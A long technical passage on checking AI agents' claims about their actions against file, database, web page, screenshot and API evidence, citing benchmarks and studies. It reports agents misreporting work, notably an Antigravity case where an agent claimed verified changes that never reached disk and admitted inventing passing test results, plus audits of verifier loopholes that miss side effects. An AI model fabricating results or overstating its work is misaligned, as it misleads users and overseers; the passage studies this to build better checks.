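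Many agents run in containers, which are isolated environments that often store files in copy-on-write layers. The original files sit in a read-only layer. When a program first writes to one of them, the file system copies it to an upper layer and changes the copy. When a program deletes one, the file system adds a marker that hides the original. The upper layer therefore serves as a list of changes, and the read-only layer keeps the old versions. The list can include files that never changed, because opening a file for writing may be enough to trigger the copy. It can also miss changes, because folders that the container shares with the host computer usually bypass the layers. If Finance is such a folder, the upper layer won't show any new invoices the agent saves there.

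An event watcher reports changes as they happen. On Linux, a program can use the operating system's inotify feature to watch a folder and receive an event whenever any program creates, changes, moves or deletes a file there. The table compares the three methods on four actions that are easy to miss or misread.

| What the agent does between S₀ and S₁ | Listings with hashes | Copy-on-write layer | inotify |
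|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a temporary file and deletes it | No trace | No trace | A creation and a deletion |
| Edits a file and then restores it | At most a newer modification time | A copy identical to the original | One or more changes |
| Renames a file | A deleted name and an added name with the same hash | A deletion marker and a new file | Two linked events, if the watcher covers both locations |
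| Reads a file without changing it | No reliable trace | No trace | An access event, if the watcher asked for it |

Event watchers also miss some changes. A watch on a folder does not cover its subfolders, so the watcher must add one for each new subfolder and may miss files created there before it does. Events wait in a queue of limited length. When the queue is full, inotify drops further events and reports an overflow. The overflow report shows that the record is incomplete but not which events are missing. The watcher also receives no events for changes that another computer makes to a shared network folder. Events do not include a file's new contents or the name of the program that changed it.

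Renaming causes the most confusion in a diff between snapshots. If an agent renames a folder of 400 photos, a comparison by path shows 400 deletions and 400 additions. The agent appears to have destroyed the photos, and the label "Renamed the photo folder" looks false. Matching the hashes of deleted and added files usually reveals the rename. This fails for any photo the agent also edited, and it can pair the wrong files if several have identical contents.

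Snapshots and events work best together, because the snapshots show what the files contain at the end and the events show what happened in between.

### Proposed changes and changes on disk

All these methods assume that the checker reads the committed state, meaning what the program has saved or applied, from where the data is stored rather than from the screen. A program can display a change before saving it, and the list of changes on the screen may look exactly like a state diff.

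*Antigravity bug* (2026), a post on Google's forum for AI developers, describes what can happen without such checks. In it, one user recounts a May 2026 session with Antigravity, Google's coding environment for AI agents. According to the user, the program displayed changes to seven files, two of them new. After the user clicked "Accept all", the agent reported that it had implemented and verified the feature, and it produced a page of passing test results.

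The user searched the whole disk for the two new files and found neither. The project's version history contained no matching change, and the only project files changed in the previous hour were unrelated logs. The user concluded that none of the seven changes had reached the disk. The post is not entirely consistent on this point, because it also quotes the agent saying the user had found one change partly in place. The evidence that the two new files were missing is stronger, since the post includes the search commands and their empty results.

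When the user asked for an explanation, the agent replied that its tools had written to a "shadow filesystem" and that it had made up the test results. Its explanation is weak evidence about how Antigravity works, because the agent also admitted that it could not see why its commands had appeared to succeed, and a model that had just invented test results could also invent a cause. A copy of the thread from 16 May, the day after the post, contains no reply from Google.

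Even if the cause was something else, the case shows that a checker should not rely on the displayed changes. A checker that treated them as S₁ would have supported a label such as "Created verify-routing.sh", which names one of the two missing files. A separate program that looked for the file on disk would have contradicted the label. The agent's own test output could not establish whether the label was true, because the agent had written that output too.

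A program can make several database changes as one transaction and then commit or cancel them all. A query through the agent's own connection may return changes that the agent later cancels, whereas a query through a separate connection normally returns only committed ones. A checker that copies only the main database file may conclude that a saved record does not exist. SQLite, for example, a small database engine that many apps include, can keep recent changes in a second file before moving them to the main one.

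### Why a file name proves little

A file with the right name in the right folder is weak evidence for the label "Saved the March invoice". The table lists four files an agent could leave under the name Invoice_March.pdf and the results of four checks on each.

| Actual contents | Right name? | Larger than zero bytes? | Opens as a PDF? | Right month and total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | No | No | No |
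| A web page with an error message | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The February invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The March invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two cases are ordinary accidents. In one run that Pysklo and colleagues describe, an agent found the correct file in Box and tried repeatedly to download it. Box redirected each request to another address, but the agent's command did not follow the redirect, so every download was empty. If the agent had saved one of these empty files under the right name, a check of the folder listing would have passed.

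A file larger than zero bytes can still be incomplete. *Antigravity bug* mentions an earlier session in which the agent reported that it had "authored" six items, but three of them had every required property left empty. A state diff would have shown six new items, so only a test of the required properties could have identified the unfinished ones.

Finding the word "March" in a file doesn't confirm that it is the March invoice, because the February invoice may ask for payment by 31 March. The checker should instead read the billing month and compare it with the expected value. Comparing hashes would often reject a correct invoice, because many programs write the time of creation into a PDF, so two exports that look the same can have different hashes. Hashes are better for testing whether two files are identical, such as the file in the Finance folder and a copy of the email attachment.

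### Database tests and unrequested changes

A database makes many content checks easier because it stores the month, the amount and the recipient in separate fields. *AndroidWorld* (2024), a benchmark of tasks on Android phones, reads files, app databases and system settings through a developer tool. It checks the databases for new and deleted rows. When reading the stored state is impractical, it checks the elements on the screen.

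A check for an expected row doesn't detect changes to other rows. In software engineering terms, a correct result satisfies both a postcondition, which requires the requested change to be present, and a frame condition, which restricts what else may change.

Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025), in *OpenApps*, test both at once. They built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, whose entire state a program can read. A task succeeds only if the state equals a target state:

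r = 1 if s_t = s_target, and 0 otherwise

The researchers chose this test because an agent could pass a narrower one while doing harm. In their example, an agent buys a flight but also sends the user's credit card details to a third party. The agent would pass a test that checked only the booking. Comparing the complete state would reveal the extra message, if the agent sent it through one of the apps that the state covers.

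Reading the stored data rather than the screen also keeps the test independent of an app's appearance, so a dark theme or an unusual font can affect the agent without affecting the test. Ullrich and colleagues used this kind of test in more than 10,000 trials, changing the colours, fonts, language and text of the apps. The average success of one model, Kimi-VL-3B, ranged from 4% to 63% depending on the version of the app.

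Full equality works for a label only if the checker can construct the target state. For "Added 'buy milk' to the to-do list", the target is S₀ with one more item. But many different messages would fit "Sent Dana a message about the invoice", so that label has no single target. It is more practical there to use assertions about the recipient, the subject and the number of messages, and to search separately for unexplained changes.

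AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as Venmo and Spotify, uses tests written for each type of task. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examined how well these tests detect unrequested changes. In one task, an agent has to send payment requests to colleagues who have not paid their share of a work dinner. The tests check which database tables changed, whether existing requests are still intact, and whether each new request matches the share that the colleague owes.

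The correct solution sends three requests. When Abrich repeated the last one, one colleague received two identical requests and an extra notification, but the tests still passed. The tests store new requests by recipient and amount, so the duplicate and the original share one entry, and no test counts the requests. A task about adding songs to a queue had the same weakness because its test compares sets of songs, which ignore repetition.

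The audit covered 48 tasks from 16 templates. In five templates, repeating the last action wrote to the database again. The tests rejected the repetition in three of these and accepted it in the other two, which accounted for six tasks. They did reject all 168 runs in which Abrich had left out requested work or changed a value. After a count was added to the tests for the two faulty templates, they rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. Agent-Diff's assertions include an expected count for each change, so they would also catch a fourth payment request. They would miss the extra notification because Agent-Diff's replicas do not model notifications.

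Agents repeat such actions without prompting. Abrich looked at 249 published AppWorld runs in which an agent had created a payment request. In 29 of them, the agent sent the same request twice, and in six of those the database ended up with two identical new requests. All 29 runs failed AppWorld's tests, so none received undeserved credit. But a label such as "Requested the dinner money from Sam" would be true in such a run, and the user would not learn from it that Sam had received the request twice.

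These results show that gaps exist, but not how common they are. Abrich designed the changes by hand after reading the tests, and tried only one kind of unrequested change, repetition, in the AppWorld audit. Abrich also heads a company that develops tools for checking automated actions. However, a preprint by S. Sun, which Abrich cites, also found gaps. Sun altered the final states of tasks in three benchmarks, and the official tests rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all changes outside the requested work.

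Abrich detected the duplicates with counters that AppWorld keeps for each table. A counter rises whenever a program adds, updates or removes a row, so it can register activity that a diff misses. If an agent adds a song and then removes it, two snapshots will match but the counter will have gone up twice. Counters do not record values, so they cannot show whether a payment request was for $20 or $200.

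In the second half of the audit, the test checks for unrequested changes in the wrong place. WorkArena sets tasks in ServiceNow, a platform for managing office work through web forms. After an agent submits a form, the test checks the requested fields in the saved record. For all other fields, it relies on a script in the web page that sets a warning flag if the agent changes one of them. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag, so the test can miss the change.

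Abrich filled in one extra field per run and called the test once, after submission. In all 36 runs that yielded a valid comparison, the test passed even though the extra value was in the saved record. Another 48 planned comparisons failed for technical reasons. When called after every field entry, the test caught the extra value in all 12 runs where the extra field came first and in all four where a drop-down list came last. It missed the extra value in all eight runs where the last entry was a text field or a link to another record, probably because the page registers such an entry only when the user leaves the field, which here meant clicking the submit button.

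A version of the test that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted all 12 correct ones. Abrich also suggests comparing the other fields of the saved record with their default values, but did not try it. For a label such as "Filled in the incident form with the requested details", that comparison would reveal an extra value that ServiceNow saved, regardless of the order in which the agent filled in the fields.

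## Checking labels against web page structure and screenshots

A checker cannot always read the files or database behind an application, because they may belong to another company or nobody may have copied them during the run. The checker may still have screenshots and copies of the web page from before and after the step. Both show what the application displayed, which can include changes it has not stored.

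### Comparing two copies of a page

Programmers call a page's element tree the Document Object Model, or DOM. An element can contain text and other elements, and it can have attributes, which are named settings such as a link's address. An invoice table, for example, contains one row element per invoice, and each row contains its cells. Scripts change the tree while the page is open, so the recorder has to copy the current tree from the browser. Requesting the page from its server again could give a different tree.

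Let T₀ be the tree before the step and T₁ the tree after it. A program that compares them first builds a matching, which is a set of pairs (x, y) where x in T₀ and y in T₁ are the same element. Each element belongs to at most one pair. The diff follows from the matching:

- Added: elements of T₁ that belong to no pair
- Removed: elements of T₀ that belong to no pair
- Changed: pairs (x, y) whose text or attributes differ
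- Moved: pairs (x, y) whose parents do not form a pair

A true label can look false if a program matches the wrong elements from before and after a step. Suppose a table lists the January, February and March invoices, and the agent deletes January. A program that matches rows by position pairs the old January row with the new February row and the old February row with the new March row, leaving the old March row unmatched. Its diff shows two edited invoices and a deleted March invoice, so the label "Deleted the January invoice" looks false. Matching the rows by invoice number correctly shows that only the January row was removed.

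Database rows have primary keys for this purpose, but few page elements have anything as dependable. Some have an "id" attribute, but many pages generate new identifiers each time they draw a component, so the same menu may be "menu-r7" in one copy and "menu-r12" in the next. Programs therefore combine several clues, such as an element's type, name, text and neighbours. Another approach gives every possible edit a cost and looks for the cheapest sequence of edits that turns one tree into the other:

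d(T₀, T₁) = min Σ cost(eᵢ), over all edit sequences e₁, …, eₙ that turn T₀ into T₁

The cheapest sequence is only a guess at what happened, and finding it can be slow on a page with thousands of elements.

The checker then removes changes unrelated to the step, such as new identifiers, advertisements, clocks and phrases like "updated 3 minutes ago". It can find these by copying the page twice before the step, a few seconds apart, and ignoring any element that differs between the copies, since the agent did not cause the difference. This will miss an advertisement that changes once a minute, so the checker may have to add some elements to the ignore list by hand. As with ignored database fields, the list should name particular elements rather than whole kinds of value.

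### What the tree leaves out

Some pages draw on a canvas, a single element that a script paints like a picture. Many online maps and design tools work this way. If an agent moves a shape on a canvas, the pixels change but the DOM tree may stay the same. An empty DOM diff is therefore no evidence against the label "Moved the logo to the top left corner", and the checker needs a screenshot or the saved drawing.

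A copy of a web page's tree does not include the contents of embedded frames. A frame shows one page inside another and has its own tree. Shops often use one for a payment company's card form. Browsers also stop the outer page's scripts from reading a frame that comes from another site. A tool that controls the whole browser can usually copy each frame separately, if the recorder is set up to do so. Some components also keep their contents in a separate "shadow" tree, which an ordinary copy of the page's HTML leaves out.

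Form values are easy to miss because the browser can hold two versions of them. When someone types "dana" into an empty address field, the browser stores the text as a property of the element, but the HTML "value" attribute normally stays blank. HTML saved before and after the typing may therefore be identical, even though the field now contains "dana". Tick boxes have the same problem. A recorder can avoid it by reading the current properties or by saving the accessibility tree, which normally includes the current values.

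A copy of the tree can also contain elements that are not visible on the page. For example, a page may keep the message "Changes saved" in its tree from the start and hide it with a style rule until it is needed. A checker that searches the tree for those words will find them whether or not the agent saved anything. With long lists, the tree may instead be missing rows, because many pages keep only the rows near the visible part in the tree. Scrolling down then looks as if some rows were deleted and others created.

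The DOM tree is the browser's copy of the data. When an agent deletes an invoice, the page may remove the row before the server has replied, then restore it if the server rejects the deletion. A DOM diff can support the claim that the row disappeared from the page, but checking that the invoice was deleted from the company's records requires evidence from the server.

### Selected, applied and saved

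A page can show a choice before it takes effect. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,910 short tasks built around 97 kinds of page component, such as date pickers, sliders and tables with filters. A program checks the committed state for each task, so an agent that picks the right value still fails if it doesn't click a required Apply or Save button.

One task uses a page with three similar tables, called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter the invoices to late payments in euros and click "Apply filters". The test passes only if both filters are active on the Invoices table, the agent applied them with that table's button, and the other two tables remain unfiltered.

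Suppose an agent on a similar page chooses both values, stops there, and labels the step "Filtered the invoices to late payments in euros". The DOM diff might look like this.

| Element | Before the step | After the step | Use to the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment status menu, Invoices | All | Late | Shows the selected value |
| Currency menu, Invoices | All | EUR | Shows the selected value |
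| "Apply filters" button, Invoices | Disabled | Enabled | Suggests that the choices are still waiting |
| Identifier of the currency menu | menu-r7 | menu-r12 | None |
| Clock in the page header | 14:07 | 14:08 | None |
| Rows of the Invoices table | Nine, including four paid invoices | The same nine | Shows that the filter is not in force |

A checker that looked only at the two menus would find the requested values and support the label. The rows contradict the label, because a table of late payments should not contain four paid invoices. If all nine invoices had been late and in euros from the start, the rows would look the same with or without the filter, and the checker would have to rely on the button or on the page's internal state. Guan and colleagues read that state with a script in each page, which they could do because they had built the pages. An outside checker seldom knows where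 a page keeps such information.

In these tests, "committed" means applied within the page, which is enough for a filter. But most readers will take a label such as "Changed the delivery address" to mean that the shop now has the new address. The screen may look the same whether the address has only been typed in the form, has been accepted by the page or has been stored by the shop.

Guan and colleagues classified failed runs by cause, using a rule-based program for 8,864 runs by five models and a language model for 2,752 runs by one model. The table shows four of the causes, each with an invented example of a label it could make false.

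| Cause of failure | Rule-based program | Language model | A label that would be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did not apply or confirm its change | 11.6% | 20.0% | "Applied the filters" |
| A menu, selection or editing mode closed too early | 19.9% | 15.0% | "Made the heading bold" |
| The agent used the wrong element or the wrong copy of it | 11.2% | 31.6% | "Filtered the invoices", when it filtered the orders |
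| The agent could not set a slider or meter to the right value | 20.2% | No separate category | "Set the load to 42%" |

These figures are shares of failed tasks, so they do not measure how often agents make false claims. For example, an agent that never clicked Apply may have said it could not finish. The categories are also approximate. When a second language model reviewed 20 of the cases, it changed the stated cause in five.

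Two runs show what a label check would find. In one, GPT-5.4 mini had to reorder the cards in a column to match a reference panel. It misread the panel, treated the column as already matching, and used all 20 steps to report that the task was complete without moving a card. A DOM diff would show that any label saying the column had been reordered was false. In the other run, GPT-5 mini had to move the role "Editor" to a list of assigned roles. Its first drag picked up the row above and assigned "Admin" instead. It later moved Editor but never removed Admin. "Assigned the Editor role" would be true of the later step, but any summary of the whole group of actions should mention Admin too.

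The same problem occurs outside web pages. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that had to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note. The paper's system picks out the important steps of a run, and a verifier model checks each one against the screenshots taken before and after it. A reviewer model then looks for gaps in those checks. In this run the reviewer raised three problems, including that the agent had not saved the file. According to the paper, the system would have reached the wrong verdict without the review.

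### Describing the change before judging it

Screenshots show canvases, frames and desktop programs, which a page's DOM does not describe well, but they are harder for a model to read. In tests by Guan and colleagues, moderate clutter on a page lowered the average success rate by 14.3 percentage points for agents that had only screenshots, but by 0.2 points for agents that also had the accessibility tree. The agents with the tree could also choose elements by number, while the others had to specify coordinates, so reading difficulty alone does not explain the gap.

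Comparing two large screenshots involves two jobs, which are finding what changed and deciding whether the change is the right one. Most checking models do both in a single answer. The method in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, called Evidence-First Reflection, separates them. It works in these steps:

1. A program converts both screenshots to greyscale and subtracts one from the other, pixel by pixel: D(p) = |G_after(p) − G_before(p)|. It marks every pixel where D exceeds a threshold.
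2. It draws a box around each group of marked pixels, discards boxes of two pixels or less and those inside the status bar at the top, and merges boxes that lie close together. It gives every remaining box a number and draws it on both screenshots.
3. It marks the place where the agent clicked with a blue circle on the earlier screenshot.
4. A model receives the two marked screenshots and a plain record such as "click at (519, 232)". It describes the change in each box and sorts the boxes into relevant changes and noise.
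5. The program removes the noise and draws the remaining boxes on clean screenshots.
6. In a second call, the model receives those screenshots, the descriptions and, for the first time, what the agent intended. It then decides whether the action succeeded.

The paper illustrates this with a click on "By date" in Chrome's browsing history. The program found five changed areas. The mouse pointer had moved away, the address had changed from the grouped history page to the ordinary one, the highlighted mode from "By group" to "By date", and the message in the middle of the page was different. The fifth change was the taskbar clock, which the model classified as noise. The model was not told until after this step that the agent had meant to sort the history by date.

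Withholding the intention is especially useful for testing labels, because a model that has read the label knows what it is supposed to find. Suppose a Save dialog is open in the first screenshot and gone in the second. A model that has already read "Saved the invoice" may describe this as a successful save, while one that knows only the coordinates of the click can report that the dialog closed. Clicking Cancel also closes the dialog, so the checker still needs to ask whether the invoice was saved.

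The measured effect of this precaution is small. When the researchers gave the model the intended action in step 4, the agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, fell from 44.83% to 43.45%, a difference of about five tasks out of 361. The experiment measured completed tasks rather than the accuracy of the descriptions. It also used intentions the agent stated before acting, and a label written afterwards, in the past tense, might influence a model more or less strongly.

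Separating the two jobs helped more than adding the boxes. With an ordinary single-call checker, the same agent completed 37.86% of the tasks. Boxes alone raised this to 38.13%, and separate calls without boxes raised it to 42.11%. When the model made the final judgment from the written descriptions alone, without the pictures, the success rate fell to 34.25%, lower than with the ordinary checker.

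The researchers also examined the failed runs by hand and, with the ordinary checker, traced 61 of 223 failures to wrong judgements about whether an action had worked. In 43 of these, the model misidentified the differences between the screenshots, and in the other 18 it identified them correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Spreadsheets were particularly difficult: wrong judgements caused 23 of the 37 failures in LibreOffice Calc.

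With Evidence-First Reflection, wrong judgements accounted for 27 of 199 failures. Misidentified differences fell from 43 to 14, but wrong conclusions from correct observations fell only from 18 to 13. The average accuracy of the judgements rose from 80.39% to 87.50%, though each method judged the steps of its own runs, so the two figures come from different sets of steps.

In one run, an agent had to enter a course in the Wednesday 12:00 slot of a timetable. It did so but also deleted the contents of other cells. The ordinary checker looked at the intended cell and approved the step. Evidence-First Reflection detected the missing text elsewhere and rejected the step, and the agent then undid the edit and tried again. For a label such as "Added the course to Wednesday at 12:00", a checker should mark the claim as supported and add a warning about the other cells.

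Even with good evidence, a model can reach the wrong conclusion. In another run, an agent had to export a picture as export.jpg, but the name in the dialog became export.jpg.jpg. The model correctly described the doubled ending but decided that the system had added it and that it was harmless, and the agent exported the file under the wrong name. An exact comparison of the file name would have caught this error, so a checker should leave such comparisons to ordinary code.

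The method's design can also cause errors. Greyscale discards colour, so a status light that turns from red to an equally bright green may produce no box. The first prompt tells the model that nothing outside the boxes has changed, and the second tells it to trust the written descriptions over the screenshots if they conflict, so a mistake in the early steps can go uncorrected and affect the verdict.

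The extra call increased the time per task by an average of 15.8% across four models on OSWorld-Verified, and by 13.3% on WindowsAgentArena, a similar set of Windows tasks. Time per step rose more, by 30.8% and 17.7%, but the agents needed fewer steps because the judgements were better. A checker that tests labels after a run has finished cannot shorten the run, so the per-step figures are a better estimate of how much time it would add.

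### When nothing visibly changes

If the screenshots before and after an action are identical, the action may have failed, it may have worked without a visible change, or its effect may not have appeared yet. Checking systems use different rules for this case.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, trained a phone agent called VeriGUI on the assumption that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. Before each action, the agent predicts its effect. At the next step, it compares the screen with the prediction and returns either "SUCCESS" or "NO_CHANGE". The researchers created examples of failure by pairing the screen from before an action with a history in which the agent had already performed that action, so every failure in the training data shows an unchanged screen. During training, a correct verdict adds 1 point to the agent's reward and a false claim of success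 subtracts 2.

The researchers defend the assumption with figures from other studies, including one in which repeated ineffective actions caused 72.3% of failures across 1,265 attempts at phone tasks. This suggests that many failed actions leave the screen unchanged. It does not follow that an unchanged screen usually means failure, because that also depends on how often successful actions are invisible. Suppose that 10 of 100 actions fail and 9 of those leave the screen as it was. If 9 of the 90 successful actions are also invisible, then:

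P(failed | unchanged) = 9 / (9 + 9) = 50%

Half of the unchanged screens would follow a successful action, even though 90% of failures leave the screen unchanged.

On a test of recovery from failed actions, the smaller version of VeriGUI chose a correct next action in 51.1% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the model it was built from. But Zhang and colleagues constructed that test from unchanged screens too, so it cannot test the assumption. They also tested the larger version on AndroidWorld, where failures arise naturally, and it completed 25.1% of the tasks, compared with 14.9% for its base model. That test covers a wider range of failures but does not measure how accurate the verdicts are. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their robustness test leaves out unintended page changes, partly completed transitions and crashes.

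The final prompt in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* is more lenient. It warns the model that in rare cases, such as choosing a colour before drawing, a correct click has no visible result, and says the model may then assume success. This is reasonable for an agent that will find out at the next step whether the line has the right colour. It is less suitable for a label, because the assumption would appear to the user as a confirmed fact.

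*Q-Reflector* prompts the model to state whether the evidence supports the expected effect, contradicts it or leaves it unobservable. These categories are almost the same as supported, contradicted and undetermined. However, the final answer must be "Yes" or "No", and the model may answer "Yes" only if the evidence supports both the effect and its usefulness to the task. An unobservable effect therefore receives the same "No" as a contradicted one.

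The verifier described by Li and colleagues can also give only two verdicts on each important step. The reviewer can request further checks if it finds the evidence weak, and the model that gives the final verdict tends to reject borderline cases. With no third verdict, stricter reviewing can lead the system to reject more successful runs. When the researchers gave the reviewer a larger model, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded rose from 86.3% to 89.1%, but the share of successful runs that the system accepted fell from 69.4% to 66.4%. These figures are for whole runs, not step labels.

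The following invented cases test the two simplest rules.

| Label and what really happened | Rule: an unchanged screen means failure | Rule: an unchanged screen can mean success | What the screenshots justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Started the download". The download began in the background. | Contradicted, which is wrong | Supported, but without evidence | Undetermined |
| "Saved the document". The Save command failed without a message. | Contradicted, which happens to be right | Supported, which is wrong | Undetermined |
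| "Opened the File menu". The click opened the Edit menu. | Does not apply, because the screen changed | Does not apply, because the screen changed | Contradicted |
| "Opened the settings panel". The panel was already open and the click did nothing. | Contradicted, which is right | Supported, which is wrong | Contradicted |

The download and the failed save look the same in the screenshots, so both claims stay undetermined until the checker looks at the disk. For the download, it should find a growing file in the downloads folder. For the failed save, it should find that the document's modification time hasn't changed.

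If an agent opens the Edit menu instead of the File menu, the screen changes but the step fails. A changed screen is therefore no more reliable as a sign of success than an unchanged screen is as a sign of failure. VeriGUI's definition covers this case, because the Edit menu would not match a prediction that the File menu would open. The verdict would then be "NO_CHANGE" even though the screen had changed, and the agent would have seen no such example in training.

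The settings panel is a case of the no-op loophole, which only the earlier screenshot reveals. The evidence would support the narrower statement "The settings panel is open." A user may care only about that, but someone trying to find out which action changed a setting will need to know whether the step opened the panel or it was already open.

The checker should first determine whether the claimed effect would have to be visible in the second screenshot. If the label says a panel opened, an unchanged screen contradicts it. Background downloads and saves with no on-screen confirmation may leave the screen unchanged, so those claims remain undetermined until the checker finds other evidence. Whether an effect would be visible also depends on whether the screenshot covers the right window, whether the comparison can detect a change as small as a text cursor, and whether the page had finished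 updating.

### Writing down the expected change first

A checker should decide what a label means before reading the evidence. *Q-Reflector* applies a similar rule to the order of the model's answer. The model first writes the conditions the action needs, then the change it should produce, then examines the evidence, and finally gives its verdict. The prompt tells the model to write the same expected change whether the later screenshot shows success or failure.

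This order of reasoning is only an instruction, because the model receives both screenshots in the same call and can see the outcome while it writes its expectation. The training did not enforce the order either. It rewarded correct verdicts and complete answers in the right format, but did not measure whether the expected change was independent of the later screenshot. The researchers did not score the quality of the expected changes separately.

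To measure the effect on completed tasks, they trained a second version of the model on the same 880 examples without the written conditions, then used both versions to advise two phone agents on 117 tasks. When the model wrote the conditions first, one agent's success rate rose from 41.88% to 46.15% (five more tasks) and the other's rose from 29.91% to 35.90% (seven more).

Four other models used the same format without new training. The first agent completed three to six more tasks with each of them. The second agent completed five more tasks with each of two models, but four and two fewer with the others. Overall, the format helped in eight of ten comparisons. Longer prompts and answers also gave the models more room to reason, which may explain part of the gain. All the tasks were on phones, and the paper does not show whether the method works as well with the windows, tabs and keyboard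 shortcuts of a desktop computer.

VeriGUI applies the same idea more strictly. It predicts an action's effect before the action happens, so it cannot adjust the prediction to fit the result. When Zhang and colleagues added a reward for good predictions to its training, correct recovery from failed actions rose from 48.1% to 51.1%. A label checker cannot do exactly this, because the step is over before anyone writes the label, but it can get the same protection by using separate model calls. One call would use the label and the earlier screenshot to describe what should have changed. Another would use both screenshots and the click's coordinates to describe what did change. A third would compare the two descriptions while consulting the screenshots. Neither *Q-Reflector* nor *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* tests this combination.

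For the label "Filtered the invoices to late payments in euros", the first call would be given a page with nine invoices, four of them paid, and would predict that at least those four would disappear from the table. The second call would describe two menus that now show "Late" and "EUR" and a table that still contains all nine invoices. Comparing the prediction with this description would contradict the label. A checker that started with the later screenshot could have taken "filtered" to mean choosing the two values.

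## API responses and effects on remote systems

Many of the changes that matter to a user happen on computers the checker can't inspect. Dana's mailbox is on her employer's mail server, and a shop keeps its orders in its own database. A change in a system outside the recorded environment is a remote effect. To check a label about a remote effect, the checker usually relies on what the remote system reported, much of it in API responses.

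An API response can mean that the requested work is finished or only that the request arrived.

### A ladder of evidence

A request passes through several stages before it has the effect the user wants, and it can fail at any of them. Evidence that it completed a later stage therefore justifies stronger wording in the step label.

| Rung | Typical evidence | Wording it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent's computer sent the request | A network log that contains the request | "Tried to submit the order" |
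| 2. The server received it | A reply from that server, even an error message | "Submitted the order" |
| 3. The server accepted it for processing | A reply with a queue number or the status "pending" | "The shop accepted the order for processing" |
| 4. The server completed the work | A reply that reports a finished result, such as a new order number | "Placed the order" or, for a message, "delivered" |
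| 5. A read-back shows the new state | A fresh query that returns the order with the right items and address | "The shop's records contain the order" |
| 6. The affected party confirms the effect | A message from the person concerned, or a record from their own system | "The warehouse has confirmed the order" |

A label's claim to a rung is supported if the record has evidence for that rung or a higher one. It is contradicted if the record shows a failure at that rung or a lower one. Otherwise it is undetermined. For example, if a restaurant's booking server replies that no tables are free, the reply is evidence for rung 2 and shows a failure at rung 3. It therefore supports "Submitted a booking request" and contradicts "Booked a table".

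When no reply arrives, the effect is undetermined. The request may never have reached the server, or the server may have carried it out but the reply was lost.

Evidence for a high rung can make evidence for the lower ones unnecessary. If the restaurant phones to confirm the table, the network log isn't needed. But a confirmation may not cover every detail of a claim. For example, Dana can confirm that an email arrived without having opened the attachment.

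### What an HTTP response promises

Most web APIs use HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages. Each response includes a three-digit status code. Codes from 200 to 299 indicate success, codes in the 400s indicate a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s indicate a failure on the server. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022) define the codes in the standard *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110).

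Several success codes correspond to different rungs. Code 201 is evidence for rung 4, because it means that the server has carried out the request and created something, such as an order. Code 202 means that the server has accepted the request but has not finished processing it. The server may still refuse to act on it later, and HTTP provides no way to send a second status code. The standard describes this response as "intentionally noncommittal" and recommends that the reply describe the current status and point to a status monitor, which the client can query to find out what happened. A checker that finds a 202 in the log should look for that later query.

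Microsoft documents a 202 response with an empty body as the normal reply to a request to send a message through its Outlook mail interface. If an agent sends the invoice this way, the reply alone supports the label "Submitted the email to Dana for sending", which is a claim about rung 3 at most.

For a successful DELETE request, the standard likewise recommends 202 if the server will probably delete the item but hasn't yet done so, and 204 if it has done so and has nothing to add. Even a completed deletion may remove only the link between a web address and what the server provided there, leaving the underlying data on the server. The label "Removed the customer's page" may therefore be supported when "Erased the customer's data" is undetermined.

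A checker also has to establish which computer sent the reply, because large services often place a gateway in front of the server that does the work. Code 504 means a gateway waited too long for an answer from the next server, so it doesn't show that the request reached that server.

### What a mail server promises

Servers pass email to one another under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, defined in RFC 5321 (Klensin, 2008). The sending server names the sender and each recipient, then transmits the message. The receiving server answers each step with a code. Code 250 after the full message means the receiving server has taken responsibility for delivering it or passing it on.

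This promise is stronger than an HTTP 202 response. Under the standard, the server must not lose the message for trivial reasons, including a later crash. If the server cannot deliver a message it has accepted, it must normally notify the sender, though the notice may come after the checker has stopped monitoring.

But a 250 reply doesn't mean the message is in anyone's mailbox. The standard also discourages failure notices for messages with hostile content, because the sender's address is often forged. It acknowledges that servers sometimes drop mail without telling the sender, but warns that this is dangerous. The absence of a failure notice is therefore weak evidence of delivery.

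The browser sends the invoice to the webmail service, the service's outgoing server sends it to the server of Dana's employer, and a spam filter there may decide which folder it goes into. Each acknowledgement covers one transfer, so a 250 from the user's own mail provider is evidence about the start of delivery, while one from Dana's employer is evidence about a point near the end.

Mail systems can also produce delivery reports, in which "delivered" means that the message reached the address the sender gave (Moore and Vaudreuil, 2003, RFC 3464). That address may belong to a mailing list, and the report doesn't show that anyone has read the message. The value "relayed" means that the message has gone to a system that may not report successful delivery.

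### "Emailed it to Dana"

The following invented records could accompany the second half of the invoice label.

| Record | What it establishes | Strongest justified wording |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry for the click on "Send" at 14:02:55 | An input event on the agent's computer, below rung 1 | "Clicked Send" |
| Network log with a request to the webmail service | Rung 1 | "Tried to send the invoice to Dana" |
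| Reply from the webmail service with code 202 | Rung 3 for the webmail service | "Submitted the email for sending" |
| Fresh query that finds the message in the Sent folder | Rung 5 for the user's own mailbox | "The Sent folder contains the email to Dana" |
| Code 250 from the mail server of Dana's employer | Rung 3 for the employer's server | "Dana's mail server accepted the email" |
| Delivery report with the value "delivered" | Rung 4 for Dana's address | "Delivered the email to Dana's address" |
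| Reply from Dana that quotes the invoice total | Rung 6 | "Dana has the invoice" |

The Sent folder is rung 5 evidence of what the user's mailbox contains, but much weaker evidence for the claim being checked, that the message reached Dana. Many services file a message under "Sent" as soon as they accept it, before any other server has taken it. A read-back of Dana's mailbox would show whether the message arrived, but the user and the checker normally have no right to look there.

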